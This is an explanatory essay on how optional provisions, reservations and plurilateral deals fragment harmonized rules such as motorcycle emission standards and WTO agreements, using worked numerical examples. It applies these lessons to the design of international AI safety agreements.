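# Optional provisions in harmonized technical rules: how they split common standards, and what that implies for AI safety agreements

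## What an optional provision is and how it can split a common rule

An optional provision, or option, is a clause that lets a party choose whether, when or in what form it applies part of an agreed rule. Governments and standards bodies write options into rules on vehicles, phone networks and trade, often because some parties would not accept the rule without them. Drafters of an international agreement on AI safety could also use options to bring in parties that would otherwise stay out, but the parties might then follow different rules under the same agreement.

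From 2016, for example, India and the European Union both tested new motorcycle models on the Worldwide Harmonized Motorcycle Test Cycle, a laboratory driving pattern from a UN rule, Global Technical Regulation No. 2 (GTR 2), but they set different emission limits. *Bharat Stage IV Emission Standards for Two-Wheelers in India* (2014), a policy note from the International Council on Clean Transportation, gives the carbon monoxide limits for slower motorcycles as 1.403 grams per kilometre in India and 1.14 in the EU. A slower motorcycle emitting 1.3 grams therefore met the limit in India but exceeded it in the EU. The nitrogen oxide limits differed much more, at 0.39 grams in India and 0.07 in the EU. The EU weighted the phases of the test somewhat differently, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but this is unlikely to explain a more than fivefold difference.

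GTR 2 came out of the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, describes the forum as a part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) where officials from several dozen countries coordinate their vehicle rules. Telecommunications standards bodies, such as the International Telecommunication Union and the industry partnership 3GPP, write the specifications that let phones and networks from different makers work together. Where a standard leaves choices open, a second document called a profile can specify which ones to use. Members of the World Trade Organization negotiate trade rules, sometimes as one package for every member (a single undertaking) and sometimes as plurilateral agreements, which bind only the members that join them.

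### The kinds of option

The vehicle forum works under two treaties, which together contain most kinds of optional provision. The 1958 Agreement produces UN Regulations. The 1998 Agreement (the United Nations' *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles*, 1998) produces GTRs. Each contracting party, meaning a state or regional organisation bound by the treaty, incorporates GTRs into its own law.

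The widest choice is which rules to join at all. Under the revised 1958 Agreement (United Nations, 2016), a new party may declare that it will not apply some, or any, of the existing UN Regulations. The German car industry association (VDA) notes in *Harmonization of conditions for approval* that many parties outside the EU do choose which regulations to apply. UNECE acknowledges in one of its resolutions that the Agreement still leaves room for divergence between countries.

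A party may also choose a limit or a test within a rule it has joined. The 1998 Agreement permits a GTR to contain alternative levels of stringency where certain countries, particularly developing ones, need them, and a party that adopts such a GTR must notify the UN which level it has chosen. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend Special Resolution No. 2* (2017) summarises a 2017 request by the international carmakers' association OICA that the forum separate two often confused terms. "Option" would mean different pass marks for the same requirement, and "alternative" would mean different methods that assess performance equally well. Parties would have had to work towards eliminating the different pass marks. The forum ran out of time for the proposal in November 2017 and again in March 2018, and in June 2018 it asked for a new draft. Both are options in the broad sense, since the party chooses,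 but different pass marks make some products lawful in one country and unlawful in another, while different methods, if they really are equivalent, mean a second round of testing for the same product.

Countries can also split a common rule by adopting it on different dates. The EU adopted the worldwide emissions test for cars in 2018, and India will use it from April 2027, according to Autocar Professional's *Government Notifies WLTP Cycle for BS-VI Emission Testing From April 2027*. The two will have tested cars differently for about nine years although a common test was available. Letting countries choose which version of a rule to apply has much the same effect. Under the 1958 Agreement, a party may issue approvals under an earlier version of a UN Regulation, and every other party may accept or reject them. This issue came up over motorcycle helmets in a document that GlobalAutoRegs summarises.

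A party can sometimes also choose who is covered. Both vehicle treaties contain a clause on overseas territories that lets a government bind its mainland and leave out an island.

An optional provision is different from a choice that a government gives manufacturers. India's 2016 motorcycle rules let a maker meet either of two limits on fuel vapour, 2 grams or 6 grams per test, but a maker that chose the 6-gram limit had to meet a stricter exhaust limit. Both versions were lawful everywhere in India, so the choice did not split the market.

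Drafters still write options into new rules. In June 2026 the forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, and UNECE presented them as a way of "preventing fragmented national approaches", as quoted in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). But according to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposal from the same year for lamps that show when a car is driving itself leaves their use to each country's own rules.

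### Reservations

A reservation is an exception that the state itself writes. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines it as a unilateral statement by which a state, on signing or joining a treaty, seeks to exclude or modify the legal effect of certain provisions for itself. Article 19 allows a reservation unless the treaty prohibits it or permits only specified reservations that do not include it. If neither exception applies, the reservation must still be compatible with the treaty's "object and purpose".

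The object-and-purpose test goes back to the International Court of Justice's 1951 advisory opinion on the Genocide Convention. In 2011 the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the Vienna Convention, tried to define the test more precisely. Under its definition, a reservation fails if it affects an essential element of the treaty, one necessary to its general tenor, in a way that impairs the treaty's reason for existing. That is still vague, and for many treaties no court will ever rule on whether a reservation passes, so the other parties judge for themselves. If a treaty limited motorcycle emissions, for example, a reservation that delayed the limit for one pollutant by two years would probably pass, but one that exempted all domestically made motorcycles probably would not.

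Article 20 governs how other states respond to a reservation. If the treaty expressly authorises the reservation, no other state has to accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. If there are few negotiating states and the treaty makes sense only when all of them apply all of it, every party must accept the reservation. In the ordinary case, the reserving state becomes a party once one other state accepts, and a state that stays silent for twelve months generally counts as having accepted. An objection does not prevent the treaty from applying between the two states unless the objecting state clearly says that it does.

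Under Article 21, a reservation's effects depend on the pair of states involved. Between the reserving state and a state that accepted the reservation, the provision applies in its modified form, in both directions. Between the reserving state and a state that objected without blocking the treaty between them, the provision does not apply to the extent of the reservation. The original text still applies among all the other parties. Ten parties make 45 pairs, so a treaty with many reservations can create a mix of obligations that is hard even to describe. Reciprocity discourages reservations, because a state that excuses itself from an obligation also excuses its partners in their dealings with it. This works for a promise that one state owes another, like a tariff cut, but it is a weak deterrent for a safety test or an emission limit, since a government that wants clean air at home gains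 nothing from permission to pollute.

### Defaults, the common baseline and mutual recognition

An opt-in rule binds a party only if the party says so, while an opt-out rule binds it unless it says otherwise. The vehicle treaties use both for the small question of whether a treaty covers a party's overseas territories. The 1958 Agreement covers them only if the party declares that it should, while the 1998 Agreement covers them unless the party excludes them before the treaty enters into force for it. A government with a firm view can get the result it wants under either clause, so the results differ only for governments that do nothing.

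The opt-out procedure now applies to a larger rule, a draft UN Regulation on automated driving, provisionally No. 185. The UN Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July 2026, and a notice from the United Nations (2026) started a six-month period for objections. If too few parties object to block it, the regulation will bind every party that has not objected.

The common baseline, if there is one, is what every party must do whichever options it chooses. For India and the EU, it was roughly the test cycle and did not include the limits. A baseline can require very little. For example, a party that votes for a GTR must put it through its domestic rule-making process, but may then decline to adopt the GTR if it gives notice of its reasons.

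Mutual recognition, the duty to accept another party's approval of a product without testing it again, largely determines how much a difference between parties matters. A party applying a UN Regulation must accept approvals from the other parties that apply it, "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking". It may keep its own national rules if it accepts an approval under the latest version of the UN Regulation as sufficient. The 1998 Agreement contains no such duty, so two parties can share a GTR test and still reject each other's motorcycles.

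Mutual recognition requires an approval to recognise. Under type approval, a public authority verifies a type of vehicle or part before it goes on sale. Under self-certification, which the United States uses, the manufacturer declares that each product complies, and the authorities may check samples from the market afterwards. The first article of the 1958 Agreement describes self-certification as a known alternative to type approval, so VDA's conclusion that the United States is "fundamentally barred" from the treaty seems too strong. The harder obstacle is probably the duty to admit cars because a foreign authority has certified them. The United States is a party to the 1998 Agreement, which imposes no such duty.

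### How fast the versions multiply

A rule with n independent yes-or-no options has 2^n compliant versions, so five options give 32. If two parties each toss a coin for every option, they have a 1/2 chance of matching on any one option and a (1/2)^5 = 1/32 chance, or about 3%, of matching on all five.

In UNECE's *Proposal for draft Amendment 2 to global technical regulation No. 2* (2010), an expert from Germany proposed adding emission limits to a regulation that had until then been only a test method. The draft had a principal set of limits and two alternative sets. A party could decide separately whether to also accept motorcycles that met each alternative, which made four versions of the regulation possible. A footnote allowed any party to request further alternatives, each of which would have doubled the number of versions.

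As a description of what parties actually do, 2^n is an upper bound. There cannot be more versions in use than there are parties, for a start, and parties do not toss coins. Say that each party has a 90% chance of picking the more popular setting of each option. Two parties then match on one option with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and on all five with probability 0.82^5, about 37%. (Two parties that lean in opposite directions can do worse than the coin-tossers.)

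These choices are also related, which the formula doesn't account for. The German draft listed four reasons why a party might want alternative limits: different priorities among pollutants, fuel use and cost; different traffic or special vehicles; a preference for separate or combined limits on hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides; and different fuel on the market. A country's fuel and traffic affect several of its choices, so countries with similar conditions will tend to choose the same options. Countries also copy each other's rules. According to DieselNet, a reference service on engine emissions, India has adopted European emission rules for cars and heavy vehicles since 2000, although it continued to write its own for two- and three-wheelers.

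The number of versions is a poor guide to the harm. If the versions differ only in how strict they are, a product built to the strictest one passes everywhere. The manufacturer spends some extra money on over-engineering but can still sell in every market. The 1958 Agreement uses this idea for whole-vehicle approvals, which can have several levels of stringency. The only approvals that a party applying the scheme has to accept are those at the highest level.

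The limits in the German draft were also meant to run in order of strictness. The draft described the principal limits as the most stringent in force anywhere, and any motorcycle that met them was expected to meet the alternatives as well. The draft's own figures did not fully support this. For the smallest class of motorcycle, the principal limit on carbon monoxide was 2,200 milligrams per kilometre and the first alternative limit was 1,870. A motorcycle emitting 2,000 would have met the principal limit but failed the alternative, which was tighter on carbon monoxide and looser on hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides. When a rule covers several pollutants, there may be no single order of strictness. The draft dealt with this by asking parties to make sure that their national law accepted any motorcycle meeting the principal limits.

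### Divergence compared with what

Several versions of a rule can be in force without its options having caused them, because the parties may have differed before the agreement and the options may only record those differences. The agreement's effect is the divergence under it minus the divergence that would have existed without it. If the result is negative, the agreement brought the parties closer together, even if several versions remain.

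Before its 2016 rules, India tested motorcycles on its own Indian Driving Cycle, with a carbon monoxide limit of 1.0 gram per kilometre. It then adopted the common GTR 2 test and a limit of 1.403. The higher number doesn't necessarily mean a looser limit, because the common cycle has higher speeds and harder acceleration. For the same reason, comparing the old Indian limit with a European one revealed little about which was stricter. Adopting the common test removed the difference in tests and exposed the difference in limits, so someone who counted only the differences left after 2016 would wrongly blame the agreement for creating that gap.

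Most of that gap was then due to close. In February 2016 the Indian government proposed new limits for vehicles made from April 2020, and *India*, a reference page on the country's motorcycle emission rules, describes them as largely aligned with the most stringent in Europe. The common test may not be the reason, since India was already following Europe on cars and might have adopted European motorcycle limits without the GTR. We can only estimate what would have happened without the agreement, using what the parties did beforehand, products the rule does not cover, or countries that stayed outside, and each of these can mislead.

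Another comparison, which is easy to make by mistake, is between an agreement with options and the same agreement without them. It nearly always makes options look bad because it assumes that every party would have signed the uniform text. Some might not have, so participation (how many of the relevant states join) has to be weighed against depth (how far the agreement makes them do more than they would have done anyway).

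To illustrate the trade-off, suppose ten states join a uniform agreement and each cuts emissions by two units more than it would have alone, for a total of 20. The agreement then adds an option to cut by only one extra unit, and five more states join. If all fifteen states take the option, the total falls to 15, but if only the five newcomers take it, the total rises to 25.

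## Three views of what options do to an agreement

The effect of an option depends on who takes it, and people who study treaties and technical standards disagree about who that will be. On the insurance view, named after a metaphor its supporters use, options mainly bring in states that would otherwise stay out, and many of these states later move to the strict version. On the dilution view, states mainly use options to carry on as before while claiming to follow the rule. On the terms view, either can happen, depending on the option's conditions: when it lapses, who may use it and what they must give in return.

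### Options as the price of joining

The more a treaty demands, the fewer governments will want to join it. In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, Helfer, a scholar of international law, describes three ways a government that wants a demanding treaty can respond. It can settle for a small group of like-minded states. It can attract reluctant states with money, technical help or other benefits of membership. Or it can offer them flexibility, such as reservations, phased obligations, a right to suspend a duty in an emergency or a right to leave. Helfer writes that such flexibility provisions "function as insurance policies".

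When a government ratifies a treaty, it doesn't know how hard compliance will be in ten years, after a recession or after a court has read the treaty more broadly than anyone intended. If it has no way out, it must plan for the worst case, so it stays away or holds out for a weaker text. A way out limits the possible loss, so more states are willing to join, and those that join are willing to promise more. Flexibility also lets a state in difficulty openly reduce one commitment and keep the others, rather than cheat.

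States seem to rarely use withdrawal, the most drastic kind of flexibility. In an earlier study of 5,416 multilateral treaties, Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004, from only 191 of the treaties.

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos supports the insurance view with evidence on what states put into their treaties. *(Re)discovering the continent* (2016) examines a random sample of agreements registered with the UN. More than 80% of the economic agreements had an end date, compared with just over half of the environmental ones. By the time the agreements entered into force, states had attached reservations to 1% of the economic ones and 32% of the human rights ones. Koremenos concludes that states choose the protection that fits the risk they face. Koremenos's earlier article, *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), found that states use end dates more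 when they are more uncertain about the future and more averse to risk. The reservation figures also fit the logic of reciprocity, which discourages reservations to trade promises much more than to human rights duties.

This evidence shows that states value flexibility, but not that they would have stayed out without it. The insurance metaphor also fits some options badly. Insurance covers a loss that may or may not happen, but a government that picks the lenient emission limit on the day it joins already knows that it doesn't want the strict one. For that government, the option is closer to a known reduction in its obligations. Holders of the insurance view do allow for this. Helfer cites a conjecture by Koremenos and two co-authors that flexibility should increase when states disagree more sharply over which version of a rule to adopt, as well as with uncertainty and the number of states.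 Still, reducing obligations is worthwhile only if it brings in enough new members, and existing members will want the reduction too.

Bernard Hoekman and Petros Mavroidis defend options on a much larger scale, that of whole plurilateral agreements. In *WTO 'à la carte' or WTO 'menu du jour'*, Hoekman and Mavroidis (2015) write that these agreements give the World Trade Organization (WTO) "variable geometry", with different members bound by different sets of rules. In *Plurilateral agreements, multilateralism and economic development*, Hoekman and Mavroidis (2025) argue that countries differ in what they want to regulate and what they can. The trading system may benefit if some of them can go ahead without discriminating against the rest or infringing their rights.

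Their main argument is that plurilateral deals should be compared with what would realistically replace them. Hoekman and Mavroidis think the realistic alternatives are preferential trade deals and clubs outside the WTO, and that both are arguably worse for the developing countries left out. Opponents instead compare plurilaterals with one set of rules for everybody. *Delivering Plurilateral Trade Agreements within the World Trade Organization*, a paper published by the British government, goes further than Hoekman and Mavroidis and presents plurilaterals as possibly the only way to preserve and extend the trading system. The argument is strong if no uniform deal is available, but negotiators who accept it too readily may give up on a uniform deal they could have had.

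Villalobos and Maas make a similar comparison for AI in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*. They consider a framework convention, a treaty that starts with general duties and leaves the details to later protocols, which its parties can join or not. Without such a convention, they think, the United States and its allies might conclude one AI treaty and a group of excluded countries, perhaps led by China, another. A convention with vague shared duties could keep both groups in one system while scientists learn more about the risks. They write that "any type of agreement might arguably be better than no agreement at all" if the alternative leaves large areas unregulated.

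Villalobos and Maas also describe how convergence could follow. The members meet regularly, fill in the missing details and set up the bodies to carry them out. The general duties are a minimum, so ambitious governments can go further at home. But they acknowledge that this has often been slow. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement entered into force eleven and twenty-two years after the UN climate convention, and two protocols to the biodiversity convention took ten and twenty-one years. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer took four months. They also warn that some governments will treat the minimum as all they need to do, and that the system will lose coherence if states join different protocols.

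### Options that empty the rule

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, describe a school board member who wants to know whether cutting orchestra rehearsals by 75% has done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds equally few in both. She concludes that rehearsals make no difference, but the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler.

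Downs and colleagues aimed the story at scholars who had noticed that states usually comply with treaties, even when nobody punishes violations, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. They reply that states choose treaties they can easily comply with, as orchestras choose music they can play. Most treaties, they argue, require only "modest departures from what they would have done" without an agreement, so high compliance is little evidence that the treaty changed anything. They therefore judge treaties by their depth instead.

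A model of two states that start with 100% tariffs illustrates the link between depth and enforcement. Each state gains if both cut their tariffs, but it gains more in the short run if it cheats while the other keeps its promise. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. States that are unwilling to punish each other will therefore tend to agree on small cuts and then comply with them.

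Downs and colleagues find many shallow agreements of this kind. The SALT II arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. The governments behind the Mediterranean Plan, an anti-pollution agreement, reached consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution then increased. The START treaty is harder for them to explain because it cut warheads by about 40% but had no enforcement provisions. They reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so the old arms race is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty. That is plausible, but it shows how much the measure of an agreement's depth depends on guessing what states would have done without it.

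The paper is about enforcement and barely mentions optional clauses, so applying it to them means extending its argument. Options let each state leave out the provisions it would find difficult. A state that picks the version it was already following will comply perfectly without changing anything, and if every state does so, the treaty will have full compliance but no effect. Compliance figures are therefore even less informative about the effect of a treaty with many options than about that of a uniform one.

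States that would have followed the strict version may also change their minds. Helfer, whose work supplies much of the case for flexibility, notes that states willing to cooperate have less reason to invest in compliance if they fear that others will use the way out. Manufacturers that pay for cleaner engines will complain to their government once competitors elsewhere are allowed to sell dirtier ones.

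Downs and colleagues suggest limiting membership as one possible remedy. Leaving out the states that would often break the rules might lose less than the remaining members gain from setting and enforcing stricter rules. But when they ask whether states have to choose between a deep agreement and a broad community, they answer, "We do not know." They also concede that new technology, changing prices, domestic political change and new ideas have done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. So states may still converge, as the insurance view predicts, if the strict version becomes cheap enough for everyone. But if cheaper technology is the reason, they might have converged without the treaty.

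Internet engineers also have a rule against options. *Architectural Principles of the Internet* (Carpenter, 1996), usually called RFC 1958, collects the design advice of the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the network's technical design. It advises designers to "avoid options and parameters whenever possible". If there are several ways to do the same thing, designers should choose one. If some options remain, the machines should settle them automatically rather than leave them to people. A product that lacks any of the required parts of a standard can't claim to conform to it. An update to the memo, *Some Internet Architectural Guidelines and Philosophy* (Bush, 2002), has a section called "Feature Richness Considered Harmful".

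The engineers worry that two machines supporting different options may be unable to communicate, even if each option works well. According to Koremenos, parties to an agreement on technical standards may argue over which standard to choose, but once they have chosen, nobody gains by departing from it. A phone maker, for example, gains little from a phone that can't connect. Arms and pollution treaties are different because a party can gain by departing from them, as when a country saves money by polluting more than its neighbours. So the engineers' advice is good evidence that options can stop products from working together, but weak evidence that they make governments less ambitious.

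The engineers also made an exception for encryption. Carpenter recommends that security protocols allow alternative algorithms, presumably because an algorithm that is safe today may not stay safe. But each of these protocols should also make one algorithm mandatory, so that any two machines have at least one in common. Carpenter calls the memo's principles a snapshot, warns against treating them as dogma, and advises adopting an almost complete solution now rather than waiting for a perfect one. Villalobos and Maas say something similar about AI treaties.

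### The terms attached to an option

The mandatory algorithm is the kind of requirement the terms view recommends attaching to a choice to limit the damage. Pelc, in *Making and bending international rules*, asks how the designers of a treaty can allow the flexibility it needs while preventing abuse. Helfer explains why this is hard. States will use flexibility whenever the rule is inconvenient if it is too easy to use, but if it is too hard to use, they may refuse to sign, or sign and then break the rule when compliance becomes unexpectedly burdensome.

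Drafters can require a state to compensate others for using the option. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, a country could temporarily raise a trade barrier if imports were seriously injuring its producers. If it didn't compensate the exporting countries, they could withdraw concessions of equal value. Countries used this clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994. But according to research that Helfer summarises, compensation and retaliation dwindled to a trivial role. GATT and WTO members came to rely instead on conditions that a country must prove it meets. Other members can challenge its claim before the WTO's dispute settlement body, as they did when the United States imposed emergency tariffs on steel in 2002. So states may stop enforcing a compensation requirement long before they repeal it.

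If an option lapses after five years, a state that wants to keep it must ask for more time. Without an expiry date, a state that wants everyone on the strict version must persuade the others to give the option up. But an expiry date works only if someone enforces it. The main human rights treaties let governments suspend certain rights during an emergency, and Helfer reports a study of how they did so between 1976 and 2007. Stable democracies with strong courts generally stated which rights they were suspending and for how long. Where courts were weak or voters couldn't easily remove their leaders, governments generally didn't say which rights, and kept the suspensions going for several years.

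Drafters can also reserve the main benefit for states that meet the highest level, as the 1958 vehicle agreement does for whole-vehicle approvals. A country may stay at a lower level, but its manufacturers then lose the right to sell abroad without further testing.

Whether a state that declines a whole agreement loses its benefits depends on the type of agreement. Adlung and Mamdouh (2017) distinguish exclusive agreements, whose benefits go only to participants, from open ones, whose benefits go to every WTO member, including those that make no concessions (*Plurilateral Trade Agreements*). To limit this free-riding, negotiators usually bring open agreements into force only when the participants make up a "critical mass", typically 80 or 90% of the world market. Exclusive agreements give countries a stronger reason to join, but Adlung and Mamdouh doubt that they are practical, because all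 of the WTO's roughly 160 members would have to consent, including those left out.

Losing a benefit can be a very effective penalty if the loss is quick and certain. From 1954 to 1978, governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, but Downs and colleagues report that discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments agreed to require special ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Port authorities could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The penalty may not be the only reason compliance improved, because the new rule was probably also easier to enforce. An inspector can see a tank more easily than a discharge in the middle of the ocean.

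Villalobos and Maas combine several such terms in their proposed AI convention. It would set specific obligations wherever states already agree, list the protocols that parties must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and make access to markets and to some benefits of AI conditional on compliance.

The weakness of the terms view is that the states that want an option also help write its terms. Discussing trade, Downs and colleagues argue that political leaders deliberately set penalties high enough to prevent constant violations but low enough that leaders can break the rules when domestic pressure is strong. If so, an option's terms will tend to be as weak as its future users need. Strict terms are most likely where the states that want them control something the others need, such as a port or a large market.

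### Ten states and one option

An example with invented numbers shows where the views differ. Ten states could each reduce a risk that they share. A strict rule requires a cut of 10 units, and four states join, for a total of 40. The drafters then add an option to cut by only 4 units, and five more states join. If k of the original four slide down to the option, the total is

10(4 − k) + 4k + (5 × 4) = 60 − 6k.

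If none of them slides, the total is 60. Each one that slides lowers it by 6, so the total ends up below the 40 it was before the option only if all four slide, which brings it to 36.

Someone who holds the insurance view would expect k to be small and some of the newcomers to move up. Each newcomer that goes from 4 units to 10 adds 6 to the total, so if all five did so and none of the original four slid, the total would reach 90.

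On the dilution view, k will be larger, and the newcomers would have made some of their cuts without the option. Suppose each would have cut by 3 units anyway. The option then adds 5 units instead of 20, the total becomes 45 − 6k, and a single sliding state wipes out the gain. The first slide also makes others more likely, because the states still following the strict rule now face one more competitor with lower costs.

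The option's terms affect the total cut. Suppose that the original four would save 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of money by sliding, and that the five newcomers would gain 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 by joining with the option. The drafters attach a charge to the option, such as the loss of some trade benefit, and a state takes the option only if it gains more than the charge. With no charge, all nine states take it, and the total cut is 36. With a charge of 4.5, none of the original four slides and one newcomer joins, for a total of 44. With a charge of 5.5, nobody takes the option and the total returns to 40. No single charge brings the total close to 60, because any charge high enough to stop the original members from sliding also deters most of the newcomers. To reach 60, the drafters would have to treat the two groups differently, for instance by offering the option only to states that lack the laboratories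 to apply the strict rule.

An expiry date can eventually turn a loss into a gain. Suppose the units are yearly cuts, the option lasts five years, and all four original members use it throughout. The total is then 36 a year, 4 less than under the strict rule alone, so the agreement loses 20 over the five years. When the option lapses, the four return to the strict rule. If one of the five newcomers also accepts that rule and the other four leave, the total rises to 50 a year. That is 10 more than under the strict rule alone, which makes up the loss in two years. If all five newcomers leave, the agreement never recovers the loss. If the members keep renewing the option, the loss keeps growing.

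### Weakest links and thresholds

So far the example has added up the cuts, which makes sense for a risk like air pollution, where every reduction helps a little. Some risks are more like a flood. If ten villages share a sea wall, the water comes in at the lowest stretch, and raising the other nine does nothing. Protection then depends on the smallest cut made by any relevant state, meaning one where the harm could start. A wall lower than the flood also stops very little, so suppose that in the example a cut below 6 units gives no protection.

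| How protection is scored | Strict rule only | Option, none of the four slides | Option, one slides | Option, all four slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all cuts | 40 | 60 | 54 | 36 |
| Smallest cut, all ten states relevant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest cut, only the nine joiners relevant | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Smallest cut, only the original four relevant | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of cuts, ignoring any below 6 units | 40 | 40 | 30 | 0 |

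The option can be essential or purely harmful, depending on which states could cause the harm. If all ten could, neither version of the agreement gives any protection, because one state stays outside. If that state is harmless, the option raises the weakest cut from 0 to 4, however many of the original members slide. If only the original four could cause the harm, the option can't help, and a single slide reduces protection from 10 to 4.

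With the threshold, the newcomers' 4-unit cuts add nothing and the total is 40 − 10k, so at best the option makes no difference. The drafters could raise the option to 6 units so that it counts, but fewer states might then join. If j newcomers join at that level, the total is 40 + 6j − 4k. With two newcomers, the total would rise to 44 if two members slid, but fall to 36 if all four did.

A weak option could still help under a threshold if newcomers later moved above it. But the benefit would depend entirely on that convergence, and until it happened the agreement would have nine members and no more protection than it had with four.

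### Where the views part

The views disagree most directly about whether options bring in states that would otherwise stay out. States that refused an agreement until it offered an option, or that left when an option ended, would be better evidence than a long list of members, which can't settle the question because some members might have signed a uniform text. Statistical comparisons of treaties can also help, but they may understate the effect of options if drafters add options where they expect states to be reluctant.

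The views also differ on whether countries' choices converge or become fixed over time. On the insurance view, a country that starts with the lenient version builds up its laboratories and its industry adapts, so the next step costs less. On the dilution view, companies invest in products that meet the lenient version and then lobby to keep it. The dates on which countries change versions can show which happened, but not always why.

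The views also differ on whether the common baseline is enough to make the options unimportant. A mandatory encryption algorithm is enough if it is strong, because any two machines can fall back on it. The motorcycle test shared by India and the EU achieved much less, because their limits remained far apart.

People who hold these views could agree about vehicles, phones and trade but disagree about whether AI safety is similar. If the serious risks come from a few states with the most advanced developers, an option that those states can use is dangerous, and an option that brings in everyone else adds little. If developers in many countries could cause the harm, a weak rule that covers all those countries may be better than a strict one that covers only four. Villalobos and Maas think some harms from AI could arrive sooner than those from climate change, or be harder to repair. If so, convergence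 that takes twenty years could come too late.

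## Whether options raise participation: comparisons across treaties

To find out whether options bring in members, researchers compare different treaties and try to allow for the other differences between them, because the best test, offering the same treaty once with an option and once without, is impossible. Some ask whether demanding treaties have fewer members, because if they don't, drafters have less reason to offer options. Others study how states use the options they are given.

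### Whether demanding treaties have fewer members

In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) counted how many countries had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties by 2006. The counts ranged from 1 to 180. They read the treaties and recorded, as a yes or no, whether each one contained features such as numerical targets, monitoring, enforcement, aid or a way of settling disputes. They then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the number of ratifications, allowing for the other features, the subject and how long the treaty had been open.

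Treaties with numerical targets had about 30% fewer ratifications, though the margin of error runs from roughly 4% to 49%. Monitoring and enforcement clauses had no detectable effect. Bernauer and colleagues concede that this is perhaps because most such clauses in environmental treaties may not be applied in practice. Treaties that promised aid to developing countries had about seven and a half times as many ratifications as otherwise similar treaties without aid. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that policymakers "do not necessarily need to water down global treaties" to attract members.

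The result for targets is the study's main evidence that deeper treaties attract fewer members, but it doesn't look very stable. An earlier version of the study, Bernauer's *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, described the same effect as minor and statistically insignificant. The published model's predictions are also far off for some well-known treaties. It predicts 64 ratifications for the Kyoto Protocol, which had 109, and 56 for the MARPOL convention on pollution from ships, which had 26.

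A bigger limitation here is that the study didn't measure options, and its yes-or-no coding can hide differences between members. Kyoto counts as a treaty with numerical targets, but most of the countries that ratified it had none, because the targets applied only to countries listed in an annex. Its large membership is therefore weak evidence of whether targets deter countries from joining.

### When each state can have its own level

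Kyoto's design resembles a case that Gilligan (2004) modelled. In the model, a treaty has to trade breadth against depth only if every member must adopt the same level of policy. Suppose five states would each cut emissions by 10 units and a sixth would cut by only 2. If all members must make the same cut, admitting the sixth state reduces the total from 50 to 12. With separate levels, the total rises to 52 because the other five still cut by 10 each.

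Gilligan also points out that the United States proposed several of the most important agreements after the Second World War and wanted them to be as broad as possible rather than limited to the most committed states. This preference would have been odd if broad membership had meant shallow commitments.

*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a 2021 conference paper on the GATT and the WTO, reports that the few studies comparing agreements have found little support for the trade-off, and it considers this consistent with Gilligan. But one of those studies, by Bernauer and colleagues, did find that numerical targets discouraged countries from joining, and it didn't record whether members could have different levels. That study is at best indirect support for Gilligan's explanation.

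Gilligan's result also depends on the five willing states continuing to cut by 10. Kyoto's annex determined which countries had targets, so a listed country couldn't simply move itself to the easier group. If an easier option is open to every state, the five could choose it too. The model therefore supports assigning different levels to different states more than letting each state choose its own.

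### Opting in and opting out of the World Court

Treaty clauses on the International Court of Justice (ICJ) provide striking evidence of how states use options. The Court can decide a dispute between two states only if both have consented. Many treaties contain a clause that gives this consent in advance, so any party can take another to the Court over the treaty without seeking further consent.

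Drafters have written this clause in several ways. Some treaties include it and say nothing about reservations, which usually leaves a state free to make one. Others expressly allow a state to opt out when it joins. In a third group, the clause applies only to parties that opt in by separate declaration. A government can get the result it wants whether or not the clause applies by default, as with the vehicle treaties' clauses on overseas territories, so the wording should make little difference if governments choose only according to their preferences.

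Galbraith's *Treaty Options* (2013) found that it makes a very large difference. Van Aaken's *Behavioral International Law and Economics* (2014) reports Galbraith's average acceptance rates, which appear below with the periods or subjects in which each kind of clause is common.

| Clause on the Court | If a party does nothing | Average share of parties accepting | Where the clause is common |
|---|---|---|---|
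| Silent on reservations | It accepts | 95% | Treaties of the 1940s and 1950s |
| Explicit opt-out | It accepts | 80% | Treaties on crime and narcotics |
| Opt-in | It doesn't accept | 5% | Environmental treaties since 1985 |

The UN climate convention lets parties opt in to the Court's jurisdiction. Only the Netherlands had done so when Hyvarinen described Galbraith's findings in *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations*. The share was slightly higher under a European protocol on heavy metals, where four of the 34 parties opted in.

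If governments feel the same about the Court whatever a treaty's subject, then 20% of them object enough to opt out, 5% are keen enough to opt in, and the remaining 75% do nothing and accept whichever default the drafters chose.

### Did the default do it?

However, governments' attitudes toward the Court may vary by field. Negotiators could be choosing opt-out clauses where most states already accept the Court and opt-in clauses where most don't. The acceptance rates would then mainly reflect what states wanted before anyone drafted the clause.

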